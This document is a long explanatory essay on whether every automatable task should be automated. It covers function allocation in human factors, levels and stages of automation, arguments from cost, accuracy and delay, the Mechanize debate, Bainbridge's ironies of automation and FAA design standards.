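# Should everything that can be automated be automated? The two maxims and the tests for tasks that should stay with people

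## The two maxims and what each one says

Automation means having a machine do, in whole or in part, a task that a person did or could do. Thermostats, autopilots and programs that calculate tax bills are all examples. Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which go to machines. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued about how to make that decision since the late 1940s. One maxim is that whatever can be automated should be. The opposing maxim is that people should keep the tasks they can do, and machines should take over only where they are needed.

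Applying either maxim takes more judgment than it appears to. Two people who accept the same maxim can reach opposite verdicts on the same task if they interpret "can" or "needed" differently.

### Where the first maxim comes from

The best-known wording comes from Alphonse Chapanis, one of the founders of human factors. In a 1970 chapter on systems engineering, which Hollnagel (2004) quotes in *Automation and human work*, Chapanis observed that engineers try to automate every function they can. He defended them on the grounds that machines do many things faster, more reliably and with fewer errors than people, and that labour is expensive. These facts, he wrote, "make it reasonable to mechanize everything that can be mechanized". Chapanis knew that this went against much of what his own field had written. He had co-written, with nine others, the 1951 report containing the Fitts list, a table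 of what people do better and what machines do better, as de Winter and Dodou (2011) recount in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. His wording is also milder than the maxim as people now repeat it, in which "should" makes automation closer to a duty than to a sound default.

The practice of automating everything possible is older than the maxim. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described large computer-centred control systems whose operators handled mainly the functions "that it proved infeasible to automate". He called these systems "semi-automatic", meaning that their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short.

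Human factors researchers came to call the maxim the left-over principle. The name refers to the tasks people are given after designers have automated everything that can be automated. Inagaki (2018), in *機能配分* ("Function allocation"), lists the principle as one of three fixed ways to divide tasks, along with choosing the cheapest division and comparing abilities task by task. He likens the tasks left for people to the scraps on the table after the machine has eaten the tasty parts. Bainbridge (1983) centred her criticism of automation on these leftover tasks, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restated that criticism in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*.

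Software engineers have their own version, "Automate all the things!" In 2012 John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, discussed this meme in *A Mature Role for Automation*, a two-part essay on his blog, Kitchen Soap. He described the idea behind it as "everything that could be automated should be automated". He noted that almost every job description in his trade asked for experience in building automation, and that reports on outages around the world prescribed more automation as the remedy. In the second part he traced the slogan back to Chapanis and the left-over principle.

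Google uses the same slogan as a heading in its published account of how its engineers keep its services running. It describes itself there as "ideologically bent upon using machines to manage machines where possible", but concedes in the same paragraph that automating every component of every system would not be appropriate. Even Google, among the maxim's most committed practitioners, treats it as a strong presumption with exceptions.

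### Three readings of the opposite maxim

People who reject the first maxim can mean different things. Negating both halves of the maxim gives "what cannot be automated should not be automated". This forbids only what is already impossible. It gives no guidance on tasks that a machine could take over, which are the only ones people argue about.

Reversing the default gives a substantive rule, under which people keep the tasks they do adequately and automation is used only where it is needed. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, adopt a version from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who wants designers to automate only where necessary and at the lowest possible level. This rule allows flight computers in some fast jets, which are too complex for any pilot to fly unaided. It is harder to apply to keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Drivers judge relative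 speed badly, and more than a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions. Manufacturers responded with cruise control that keeps the distance automatically, but Young and Stanton would rather use the same sensors to warn drivers about the gap and let them adjust it themselves.

The opposite rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to automate a task, who must show that automation is needed. But the rule leaves open what counts as doing a task adequately. In the cruise control case, someone could cite the same collision figures as proof that drivers do not do the task adequately and that a machine should do it.

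The remaining reading is simply that "can" does not imply "should". In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a memorandum for NASA, the American space agency, Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry (1980) wrote that the question about any cockpit function was "not whether a function can be automated, but whether it should be". Strictly, this reading claims only that there is at least one task a machine could do but should not. It doesn't specify which task, so it is compatible with a great deal of automation. Wiener and Curry credited automatic ground-proximity warnings with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft that flew into terrain, and they thought cockpit automation was a very good investment on economic grounds. They also suspected that it might already have gone past its best point. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had gone further in 1976, arguing that people should withhold certain tasks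 from computers whatever computers could do.

An engineer who accepts that not everything that can be automated should be automated still has to decide whether a particular task should be. Wiener and Curry called this an age-old question in their profession and admitted that designers had few guidelines for answering it.

### What "can be automated" means

A hypothetical benefits office illustrates the problem with "can". The office receives 1,000 claims a week from people who have lost their jobs or fallen ill. Caseworkers read each form and calculate what the rules entitle the claimant to. They then approve and pay the claim, or refuse it and send a letter explaining why. The office could automate four tasks: reading forms, calculating entitlement, approving claims and refusing claims.

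Suppose that a program reads 980 of the 1,000 forms correctly each week and that caseworkers, who tire, read 970 correctly. On average, the program can do the task slightly better than people can. Now suppose that all 20 misread forms come from the 40 claimants who fill theirs in by hand. The program gets half of that group's forms wrong every week, so handwriting is a condition in which it cannot do the task reliably, although its average accuracy doesn't show this.

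The office can't tell from either figure whether it can run the program without a person standing by. If the program flags every form it can't read, a caseworker only has to check those. If it misreads them without flagging them, someone has to check all 1,000 forms to find the 20.

In real systems too, a task can meet one of these senses of "can" and not another. Google moved the databases behind its advertising products onto machines where programs restart often, and each restart of a main database meant switching to a backup. An engineer needed 30 to 90 minutes to make the switch, but the service needed it done in less than 30 seconds. Google's engineers wrote a program called Decider that made the switch in under 30 seconds 95% of the time. An occasional slow switch was tolerable, so no one had to supervise Decider or be called when a single database failed.

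Another of Google's programs treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data. On one very large cluster, engineers had deliberately left the first disk unused to gain speed. The program wiped the entire cluster, and the data survived only because there were copies elsewhere. The program could do its job in the conditions its designers had anticipated, which did not include machines that stored data but left the first disk unused.

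Whether a task "can" be automated often depends on cost as well. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, in a passage that Kitchen Soap quotes, point out that two sorts of work are left to people. Some tasks are too complex or too irregular for a machine. Others, such as sweeping the floor or loading a conveyor belt, stay with people because automating them would cost more than it brought in. When designers say they have automated everything they can, they may mean everything that is profitable to automate, in which case they have already judged what they should automate.

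If a task counts as automatable only when a machine can do all of it reliably, the two camps come close to agreeing. Hollnagel finds that Chapanis's reasoning makes good sense only if designers limit automation to functions for which they can guarantee that the machine will always work correctly and never suddenly need a person. He adds that such functions are rare. Young and Stanton, who start from the opposite side, want designers to hold automation back until it can assume "all of the task in all situations". Under this strict definition, even the word-for-word inversion has practical consequences, since "do not automate what a machine cannot do completely" would rule out many systems that people use every day. The maxims still differ on tasks that a machine could do completely but that people already do well enough, which designers should automate under Chapanis's maxim and leave to people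 under Endsley's.

### Levels and stages of automation

So far the choice has looked like yes or no. Designers in fact have many intermediate options, and human factors researchers describe them with two ideas. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from none to all of it without asking. The best-known scale, which Kitchen Soap reproduces, comes from a 1978 study by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of undersea machines that people operate from a distance. It has ten levels. Applied to refusing a claim at the benefits office, they look like this:

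| Level | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | The caseworker does everything, without help from the computer |
| 2 | The computer lists all the possible decisions |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one decision: refuse |
| 5 | The computer sends the refusal if the caseworker approves |
| 6 | The computer sends the refusal unless the caseworker vetoes it within a set time |
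| 7 | The computer sends the refusal and always informs the caseworker afterwards |
| 8 | The computer sends the refusal and informs the caseworker only on request |
| 9 | The computer sends the refusal and itself determines whether to inform the caseworker |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, and no caseworker has any part in it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes a great deal, because a claim whose caseworker is off sick stays open at level 5 but is refused at level 6. From level 7 upwards, a caseworker can only undo a refusal after it has gone out.

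The scale measures how much the office lets the machine do, not how well the machine does it. A manager can run a bad program at level 10. Some other scales combine the two measures. Young and Stanton's scale runs from 0 to 5, and they define full automation as a system that needs no human oversight because it copes with every situation.

The stage of automation is the part of a task that the machine does. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four stages in 2000: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. Allspaw reported that people at Etsy decided what new code to release and when, and the computer handled how. In the benefits office, reading forms is part of gathering information, and calculating entitlement is part of analysis. Approving and refusing both involve choosing an action and carrying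 it out. With ten levels at each of four stages, a single process has 10,000 possible arrangements. Most of them make little sense, but someone told only to "automate it" still has to choose among the rest.

Levels and stages help people describe an arrangement precisely but don't help much with choosing one. Young and Stanton complain that such scales were largely descriptive and gave designers no reason to allocate a given task to a person or a machine. In the office, for example, approving a claim and refusing it occupy the same stages, and the office could run both at the same level. Yet a wrong approval costs the public some money, while a wrong refusal may leave a household without its rent. Any reason for treating the two tasks differently has to come from outside the scale.

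### What would make a test principled

We still need a test for which tasks should stay with people, and not every test deserves trust. A principled test is a criterion that is stated in advance, comes with a reason, and gives the same result when different assessors apply it to the same task. Whoever proposes it should also be able to say what would change the verdict.

Stating the criterion in advance matters because a manager who has already bought the software can nearly always find some standard by which it does well. Giving a reason for the criterion matters because even a clear criterion, fixed beforehand, can be silly. Under the rule "Automate every task whose name begins with a vowel", the benefits office would automate approving and nothing else, and every assessor would agree on the result, even though a task's name has no bearing on whether it should be automated.

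Most everyday guidance fails to bring different assessors to the same answer. "Automate where appropriate", for example, lets each assessor keep the view they already had. The first maxim has the same defect as long as "can" stays vague. An assessor who looks at averages would hand the reading of forms to the program with 980 correct readings, while an assessor who asks about every condition would not. An organisation can easily check for this defect by giving two people the same facts about the same task and comparing their answers.

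Suppose the office keeps refusals with caseworkers because the program misjudges medical evidence. A better program should then reverse that choice. No gain in accuracy will reverse it if the reason is instead that a person who loses an income is owed a decision by another person. An office that never states its reason cannot tell when to reconsider. De Winter and Dodou note that the 1951 report qualified its own list with a warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do.

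Allspaw doubts that any short answer exists. In Kitchen Soap he calls the value of automation "extremely context-specific, domain-specific, and implementation-specific". He may be right about the value, but that doesn't rule out a test that takes context into account. Assessors using it can reach different verdicts for a benefits office and a database, provided that two assessors who know the same facts about the office reach the same verdict.

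A test can also meet all these conditions and still be a bad test. Once someone defines "can", the first maxim meets them fairly well, because Chapanis gave a reason for it, assessors can measure what it requires, and the verdict changes when the machine improves. People can still dispute whether speed, reliability and cheap labour are good enough reasons. The opposite rule needs more work before anyone can apply it consistently, because someone has to decide how well people must do a task for their performance to count as adequate. The office might require 95 correct decisions in 100, but it would then have to justify that number to its claimants.

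## The case for automating whatever can be automated

People who defend the first maxim today use four arguments, and Chapanis had already made the first two. Machines are more consistent and accurate than people. They are cheaper, so more people get served. They spare people dull or dangerous work. And where a machine would save lives, more people die each year it is delayed. Speakers often don't separate these arguments, but they can lead to different choices of machine. If the more accurate program is more expensive, an office that cares only about accuracy should buy it, but one that cares only about cost should accept a worse program.

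### Consistency and accuracy

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, used the word "noise" for the scatter in people's judgments of the same case. At a 2018 conference that MIT Sloan reported on, he said the big advantage of algorithms was that "they don't have noise". A fixed formula gives the same claim the same answer every time. (Chatbots are a partial exception, since most of them choose their words partly at random and can answer one question in two ways.)

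Court rulings give an idea of how much noise there is in human decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar cases and compared the rulings. A single judge reached similar outcomes in similar cases 76% of the time, while two different judges agreed only about 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. For 17 of the 21 judges, a short series of questions about facts such as the defendant's age and pending cases could reproduce at least 85% of the rulings. The researchers say they do not advocate replacing judges with algorithms. A defender of the maxim would ask why not, if the outcome depends so much on which judge hears the case.

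Consistency alone is a weak reason to automate, though, and a defender of automation must also show that the program is accurate. By those figures, a court could raise agreement from 55% to 76% by sending every case to one judge, but this would not be an improvement if that judge were unusually harsh. A program is even more consistent than one judge because it applies the same rule to everyone, so a bad rule does harm in every case it covers.

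The older evidence on accuracy favours machines by a small margin. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey of studies in psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, in which statistical methods consistently beat human judgment by 0.12 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call even 0.2 a small effect. These studies tested statistical models, so the figure is little guide to the size of the gap with current AI. Several scholars concluded from this research that people should pick out the facts that matter and a model should combine them. That would automate the analysis of information but leave people some of the work of gathering it, which is well short of automating everything.

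The economist Arnold Kling responded to *Noise*, the book Kahneman wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Should Humans Be More Like Machines?* He argued that reducing noise amounts to asking people to behave like machines, and that computers will take over more fields because they are better at it. Kahneman was more cautious. According to The Conversation, he thought AI was not yet ready for many fields of judgment, but that human judges could become superfluous wherever problems had a regular structure and enough data had built up.

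Measuring accuracy also requires a right answer to compare with. There is one for whether a claimant's savings exceed the legal limit, but nobody can look up a right answer to whether the limit is fair, so the accuracy argument gives no reason to have a program decide that question.

### Cheapness and reach

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize, argue from cost using the example of cleaning. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare a cleaner who has a vacuum or a robotic arm with a humanoid robot that cleans rooms alone. The cleaner has to be in the room however good the tools are, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. In a companion essay, *Life after work* (2025), they point out that reapers and combine harvesters let people produce more food per hour of work,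 and that power looms helped make clothing cheap.

People who now go without a service have the most to gain from automating it. Suppose that claims at the benefits office rise to 1,500 a week while its caseworkers can still decide only 1,000. They get 97 in 100 right, which makes 970 correct decisions, and 500 households wait. A program that gets only 95 in 100 right could decide all 1,500 claims, 1,425 of them correctly. Many more households would get the right decision on time, even though the program is less accurate than the caseworkers.

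But the office could do better by keeping the caseworkers on their 1,000 claims and giving the program the 500 that nobody would otherwise reach. The caseworkers would decide 970 claims correctly and the program 475, for a total of 1,445. The program's low cost by itself therefore supports adding machines where people are in short supply. To justify replacing the caseworkers too, the manager must show that the money saved on their wages would do more good than the 20 extra mistakes would do harm, and that the office would spend it that way.

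### Dull and dangerous work

The argument from danger can justify using a machine that does the job worse than a person. For example, a company might check the inside of storage tanks for cracks by sending in either an inspector, who finds 98 cracks in 100, or a robot, which finds 90. If fumes in the tanks kill an inspector every few years, the company has a good reason to send the robot.

How strong this reason is depends on who would be harmed by the eight additional cracks that the robot misses. If a leak would only spoil the contents, the company is giving up money to protect inspectors' lives. If the tank holds poisonous gas and stands beside a school, using the robot moves the danger from the inspector to the children. Sending the robot in twice may not help much, because it will probably miss the same cracks again.

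The argument also supports moving people out of dangerous places, which is different from taking decisions away from them. A diver who steers one of Sheridan and Verplank's undersea machines from a ship can stay out of the water and still make every decision.

Dull work needs separate treatment because workers differ in what they find dull, and they usually need the pay. Barnett and colleagues compare the end of paid work with the end of child labour. Farm children once helped from the age of five because their families could not afford to let them be idle. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments then built schools and outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect that future law may treat human labour in general as superfluous "or even inhumane".

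Their comparison also shows that anyone who defends automating dull work for the worker's sake has to say where the worker's money will come from, or at least what other job is open. Children could stop working because their families no longer depended on their wages. Someone who loses a tedious job that provided the household's only income has not been spared anything. The job that remains may also be duller than the old one, as Bainbridge's criticism of leftover tasks suggests.

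### When delay costs lives

Self-driving cars are the usual example. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, uses a model to compare introducing them early with waiting. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer. In another, regulators keep them off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives in the United States and the late ones 580,000. The early cars have 20 more years to save lives, and they improve faster because they learn from the miles they drive. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

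This argument reverses the burden of proof in Endsley's rule, so that whoever wants to wait must account for the deaths. In a 2023 manifesto covered by Fortune (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI would have prevented them but was stopped from existing. Doctors have made the case more soberly. In May 2026 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter urging governments to clear the way for driverless cars, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). They relied on a study of crash data from Waymo, the leading operator, written by Waymo's own employees. In an earlier interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), Slotkin complained that people accept reckless human drivers but "want the robots to be perfect".

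The argument works only if the machine reduces the total number of deaths. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, the journalist David Zipper (2026) doubts that anyone has yet shown this. He also says that pleasant driverless rides may lead people to travel more. If a car is 10% safer per mile but people travel 12% further, deaths rise slightly. Kalra and Groves allowed for changes in how much people drive. Kalra worried that a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right time to introduce the cars was somewhere between when they were "just better than average" and when they were "nearly perfect".

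Because the cars learn on the road, the same reasoning could support deploying cars that start out as worse drivers than people. That would mean allowing additional deaths among today's road users to prevent a larger number later. Many people would refuse even if the total were lower, and a calculation of lives saved doesn't show why they should agree.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the argument to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, because 170,000 people die every day and such an AI might cure disease and ageing. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if the AI worked as hoped. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true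 if *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist. A catastrophe would also prevent all later generations from existing, and someone who gives weight to those generations would accept far less risk. Even on Bostrom's terms, the best policy is usually to wait some years, though fewer than ten, if the risk starts high and safety research reduces it over time. Under many of his assumptions, he favours developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. His calculation concerns lives, so it doesn't bear on whether a company should automate its invoices.

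### The Mechanize argument

Barnett gives the same reason for speeding up AI. In a discussion that Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, began on the forum LessWrong, Barnett wrote that faster progress would bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. With Besiroglu and Erdil he has also built a broader argument, which covers virtually every job. Across their two essays it runs as follows:

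1. Societies end up building any technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
2. Machines that replace workers offer such advantages, and tools that merely assist workers cannot match them.
3. Full automation is therefore coming, whatever anyone prefers.
4. Wages will then collapse, possibly below what a person needs to stay alive.
5. Output will grow enormously, and people will live on investments, property and government payments.
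6. Most people will therefore be much better off, and it is right to hurry.

The three have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their start-up's launch announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, says the company develops virtual work environments that AI companies can use to train systems to do jobs. Both essays end with a job advertisement for software engineers. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him "a traitor" when he announced the start-up.

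They are more pessimistic about wages than most critics of automation, so their argument depends on the other sources of income. They note that public social spending in developed countries rose from under 10% of national income in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st. They calculate that if full automation multiplied output by ten and American tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult pensioner over $150,000 a year. Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They concede that people who own almost nothing when automation arrives might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, but most of the world's people live elsewhere and are not citizens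 of such countries.

Luke Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, replied that Qatar is an exception among oil states. Governments that live on oil revenue have little reason to invest in their citizens, and most don't. This also weakens the evidence from social spending, which grew while governments depended on people who worked, paid taxes and could go on strike, because governments would no longer depend on them under full automation. Drago also quoted an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, and warned that people might then lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. So the argument that people in general would prosper even as wages fell requires a political forecast, because economic growth alone cannot guarantee that outcome.

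### Is full automation inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues support their claim of inevitability with cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents and without knowing of each other. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and tax-collecting bureaucracies. To the objection that societies have held back nuclear power, Barnett and colleagues answer that coal and gas were available as substitutes. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning is a harder case for them, but they reply that its competitive advantages would take decades to appear and that a single generation of restraint proves little.

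Drago calls this way of thinking "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. His main example is renewable energy, which governments and investors funded until it could match fossil fuels on cost. He wants the same support for AI that assists people. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual users.

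Drago's examples count against the broad claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about overwhelming advantages. Solar power succeeded because it became a good substitute, but nobody yet knows whether AI that assists people can compete with AI that replaces them, and Drago admits he can't guarantee it. He also argued that assistive tools were already producing value while AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were still unreliable. That was a fair description in 2025, but agents have improved a great deal since. His complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable is harder to answer. If a technology is judged to lack a decisive advantage just because people held it back, no historical case could refute the theory.

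### From "will happen" to "should happen"

Even if full automation is certain to come, it does not follow that it should come sooner. Death has been certain for everyone so far, yet Barnett hopes to postpone it. One participant in the discussion that Kulveit began compared the situation to a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. The car will certainly stop, but the passengers would much rather the driver braked gently than hit a wall.

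If automation were certain, campaigning for a permanent ban would be a waste of effort. But it would still be an open question when automation happens, which jobs go first and who owns the machines. Those factors determine whether people have another income by the time they lose their wages.

The founders' plans assume that the date of full automation is not fixed. If other companies would automate the economy by the same date without Mechanize, Mechanize saves no lives by joining in. If Mechanize can bring the date forward, people have some control over it and need a reason to prefer an earlier date. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil offer one in a separate part of their essay, where they argue that full automation is desirable because of the cures and wealth it would bring. This repeats the argument from delay and the forecast about incomes, and the claim of inevitability does nothing to strengthen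 it.

Even if both held up, they would show that automating the economy as a whole does more good than harm, which is compatible with leaving particular tasks to people. Barnett expects people to keep some tasks. In the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that people may keep earning money from services for which customers prefer a human, and suggested childcare as a possible example.

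## The case for automating only where it is needed

Childcare may stay with people because parents want a person to do it. Human factors researchers have a reason for leaving tasks to people that would hold even if nobody cared who did the work. In most automated systems people still do part of the job, and the tasks a machine takes over affect how well people do the rest. The whole system can therefore perform worse even when the machine does all of its tasks better than people would.

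Suppose that 900 of the benefits office's 1,000 weekly claims are simple and 100 are hard. The caseworkers decide 891 of the simple claims and 79 of the hard ones correctly, for a total of 970. The office then buys a program that gets 895 of the simple claims right, and the caseworkers keep only the hard ones. Because they no longer see ordinary claims, they become worse at noticing what is odd about an unusual one and get only 70 of the hard claims right. The total falls to 965, even though the program makes fewer mistakes on simple claims than the caseworkers did. With more time for each hard claim, the caseworkers might instead get 85 right, and the total would rise to 980. The manager can't tell from the program's accuracy which of these will happen.

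Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argue, in a passage that Kitchen Soap quotes, that designers don't usually get the best overall system by automating each part wherever it saves money and leaving the operator to manage the rest. Hollnagel and Dekker blame the substitution principle, the assumption that a designer can replace a person with a machine without changing anything else. This is true only if the parts of the system don't interact. A machine can replace the clerk who stamps the office's envelopes without affecting the caseworkers, but replacing the people who read the forms changes how much the caseworkers know about each claimant.

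Hollnagel and Dekker also object to treating variation in how people work as a defect. They describe a study of anaesthetic teams given a new system for monitoring patients during heart operations. Before each operation the teams had to reconfigure its display to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to call the reconfigured screen the "normal" one. This variation differs from the noise that Kahneman complained about, such as two judges ruling differently on the same facts, which helps nobody. The monitoring system was usable only because staff adapted to something its designers had not foreseen.

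### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the case is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants in which operators watched an automatic control system and took over when something went wrong. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Engineers automated plants to depend less on operators, yet the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the operator's contribution might become.

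Bainbridge began with the designers. When they automate a plant because its operators make mistakes, they add their own mistakes to the system. She considered these a major source of trouble but had no figures to cite, because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers so hard to interpret. Hollnagel and Dekker give a later example, the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had added software to smooth out differences between the new model and older ones, and insisted that pilots moving to the new model needed no further training. Nobody told the pilots that the software existed. The software forced the aircraft into dives from which the crews had little chance of recovering.

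Operators then get the leftover tasks. These form an arbitrary collection, which nobody chose on the grounds that people do them well, and designers may give little thought to supporting them. One of these tasks is taking control in an emergency, and Bainbridge went through what it demands:

- **Practised control.** Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible. Novices overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again.
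- **Knowledge of the plant.** People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
- **A picture of the present state.** Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act within seconds of an alarm has no time for that.

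An emergency also tends to call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on experience that would not be replaced, since many of the people monitoring them had once run the process by hand and their successors would not have. If she was right, a trial of a few years could make a plant look safer than it would be later, because the original operators would still be there to step in when the automation failed.

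Watching the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, also describes monitoring as something people are "not particularly good at doing".

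Even an attentive operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it if the company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same human judgment that the company thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a good control system can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, the controller may open a valve wider and wider to keep the pressure steady, so the gauge looks normal until the valve can open no further.

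Some of Bainbridge's remedies relied on automation. When a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If shutting down was simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. But an aircraft in flight can't stop, and operators of such systems need regular practice, either at the real controls for part of each shift or in a simulator. A simulator, though, cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. A manager who compares the price of a machine with the wages it saves will miss this expense.

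Training does not always solve the problem. Young and Stanton point to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a professional crew's understanding of the situation did not match how the aircraft's automated systems represented it.

Bainbridge reasoned from a handful of studies and did not compare accident rates with and without automation. Her paper gives good reason to expect problems that designers overlook, but we can't tell from it whether those problems outweigh the benefits. In commercial aviation they evidently have not, because flying has become much safer since 1983 while cockpits have become more automated. The experiments she reviewed on computer assistance also had mixed results. In one comparison, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator, control was better with an autopilot. She took this to mean that assistance is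 most useful when the workload is high, which supports automating where people need help more than it supports leaving everything to them.

### The left-over principle and the lowest-level rule

Hollnagel's proviso to the left-over principle is that the automation must always work and never suddenly need a person. In the book that Kitchen Soap quotes, he and Woods therefore concluded that designers should attempt full automation only when they can anticipate "every possible condition and contingency". Without the proviso, they argued, the principle implies a "cavalier view of humans". Designers who follow it give people whatever machines cannot do, without asking whether people can do it. These designers may have automated the plant because they thought people unreliable, yet they depend on people to cope with anything.

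Taken literally, the demand to anticipate everything would rule out even a thermostat. The other part of the proviso, that the machine must never suddenly need help, is more useful. A thermostat meets this requirement because, if it breaks, the room gets cold and the occupants have plenty of time to notice. Google's Decider also meets it, since no engineer had to stand by for its slow switches.

For the many tasks that fail this condition, Endsley advises automating only where necessary, and at the lowest possible level. According to Young and Stanton, she also found that automation helps people's awareness of a situation more when it gathers information than when it chooses or carries out actions. Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office wrongly refuse claims because they overlook payslips in long files. Under Endsley's rule, the office would start with a program that finds and displays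 the payslips. If wrong refusals continued, it might let the program suggest a decision. It would let the program send letters by itself only if that failed too.

Official standards stop short of Endsley's rule. *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) is the current design standard for systems operated by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. It is approved for use by all FAA departments. Designers working to it may automate a function only if the system then performs better without any loss of human involvement, situational awareness or human performance, and not just because the technology is available.

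This rejects the first maxim. The FAA's condition is that automation makes the system work better, whereas Endsley's is that people need the help. If air traffic controllers already did a task well and a program did it slightly better, the program might meet the FAA's condition but not hers. The clause about human involvement is harder to apply, because almost any automation reduces someone's involvement in a task.

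For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the standard comes closer to Endsley's rule. Automation of these tasks should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), however good the machine is. But the standard sets no threshold for "greater" risk, so two assessors could disagree about whether the limit applies to a task.

The limit may not last. In *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) drafted a replacement chapter. They kept the warning against automating a task just because the technology is available, but made the condition about better performance a recommendation instead of a requirement. According to their checklist of the old rules, the new chapter has no equivalent to the limit on risky tasks.

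### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton think designers should hold automation back until it can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then hand everything over at once. They call this the cliff-edge principle because the person's share of the work drops from nearly all to nothing in one step. They think it is a mistake for an organisation to move up a ten-level scale of automation one level at a time as its software improves, because people and machines work together worst at the middle levels.

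Automation is most dangerous when it is almost reliable enough to be left unsupervised. A driver whose car makes a steering error every day will keep watching the road. If the car makes one error a year, the driver learns to rely on it and is unlikely to be ready when the error comes.

An earlier form of this idea appears in the FAA's *Automation*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of the standard, which advised designers to automate whole "behavioral modules" or leave them entirely manual. A module is a set of actions that a person has practised together until they take very little effort. Automating only part of one brings no advantage and may make performance worse. The 2016 edition omits this rule from its section on dividing tasks between people and machines.

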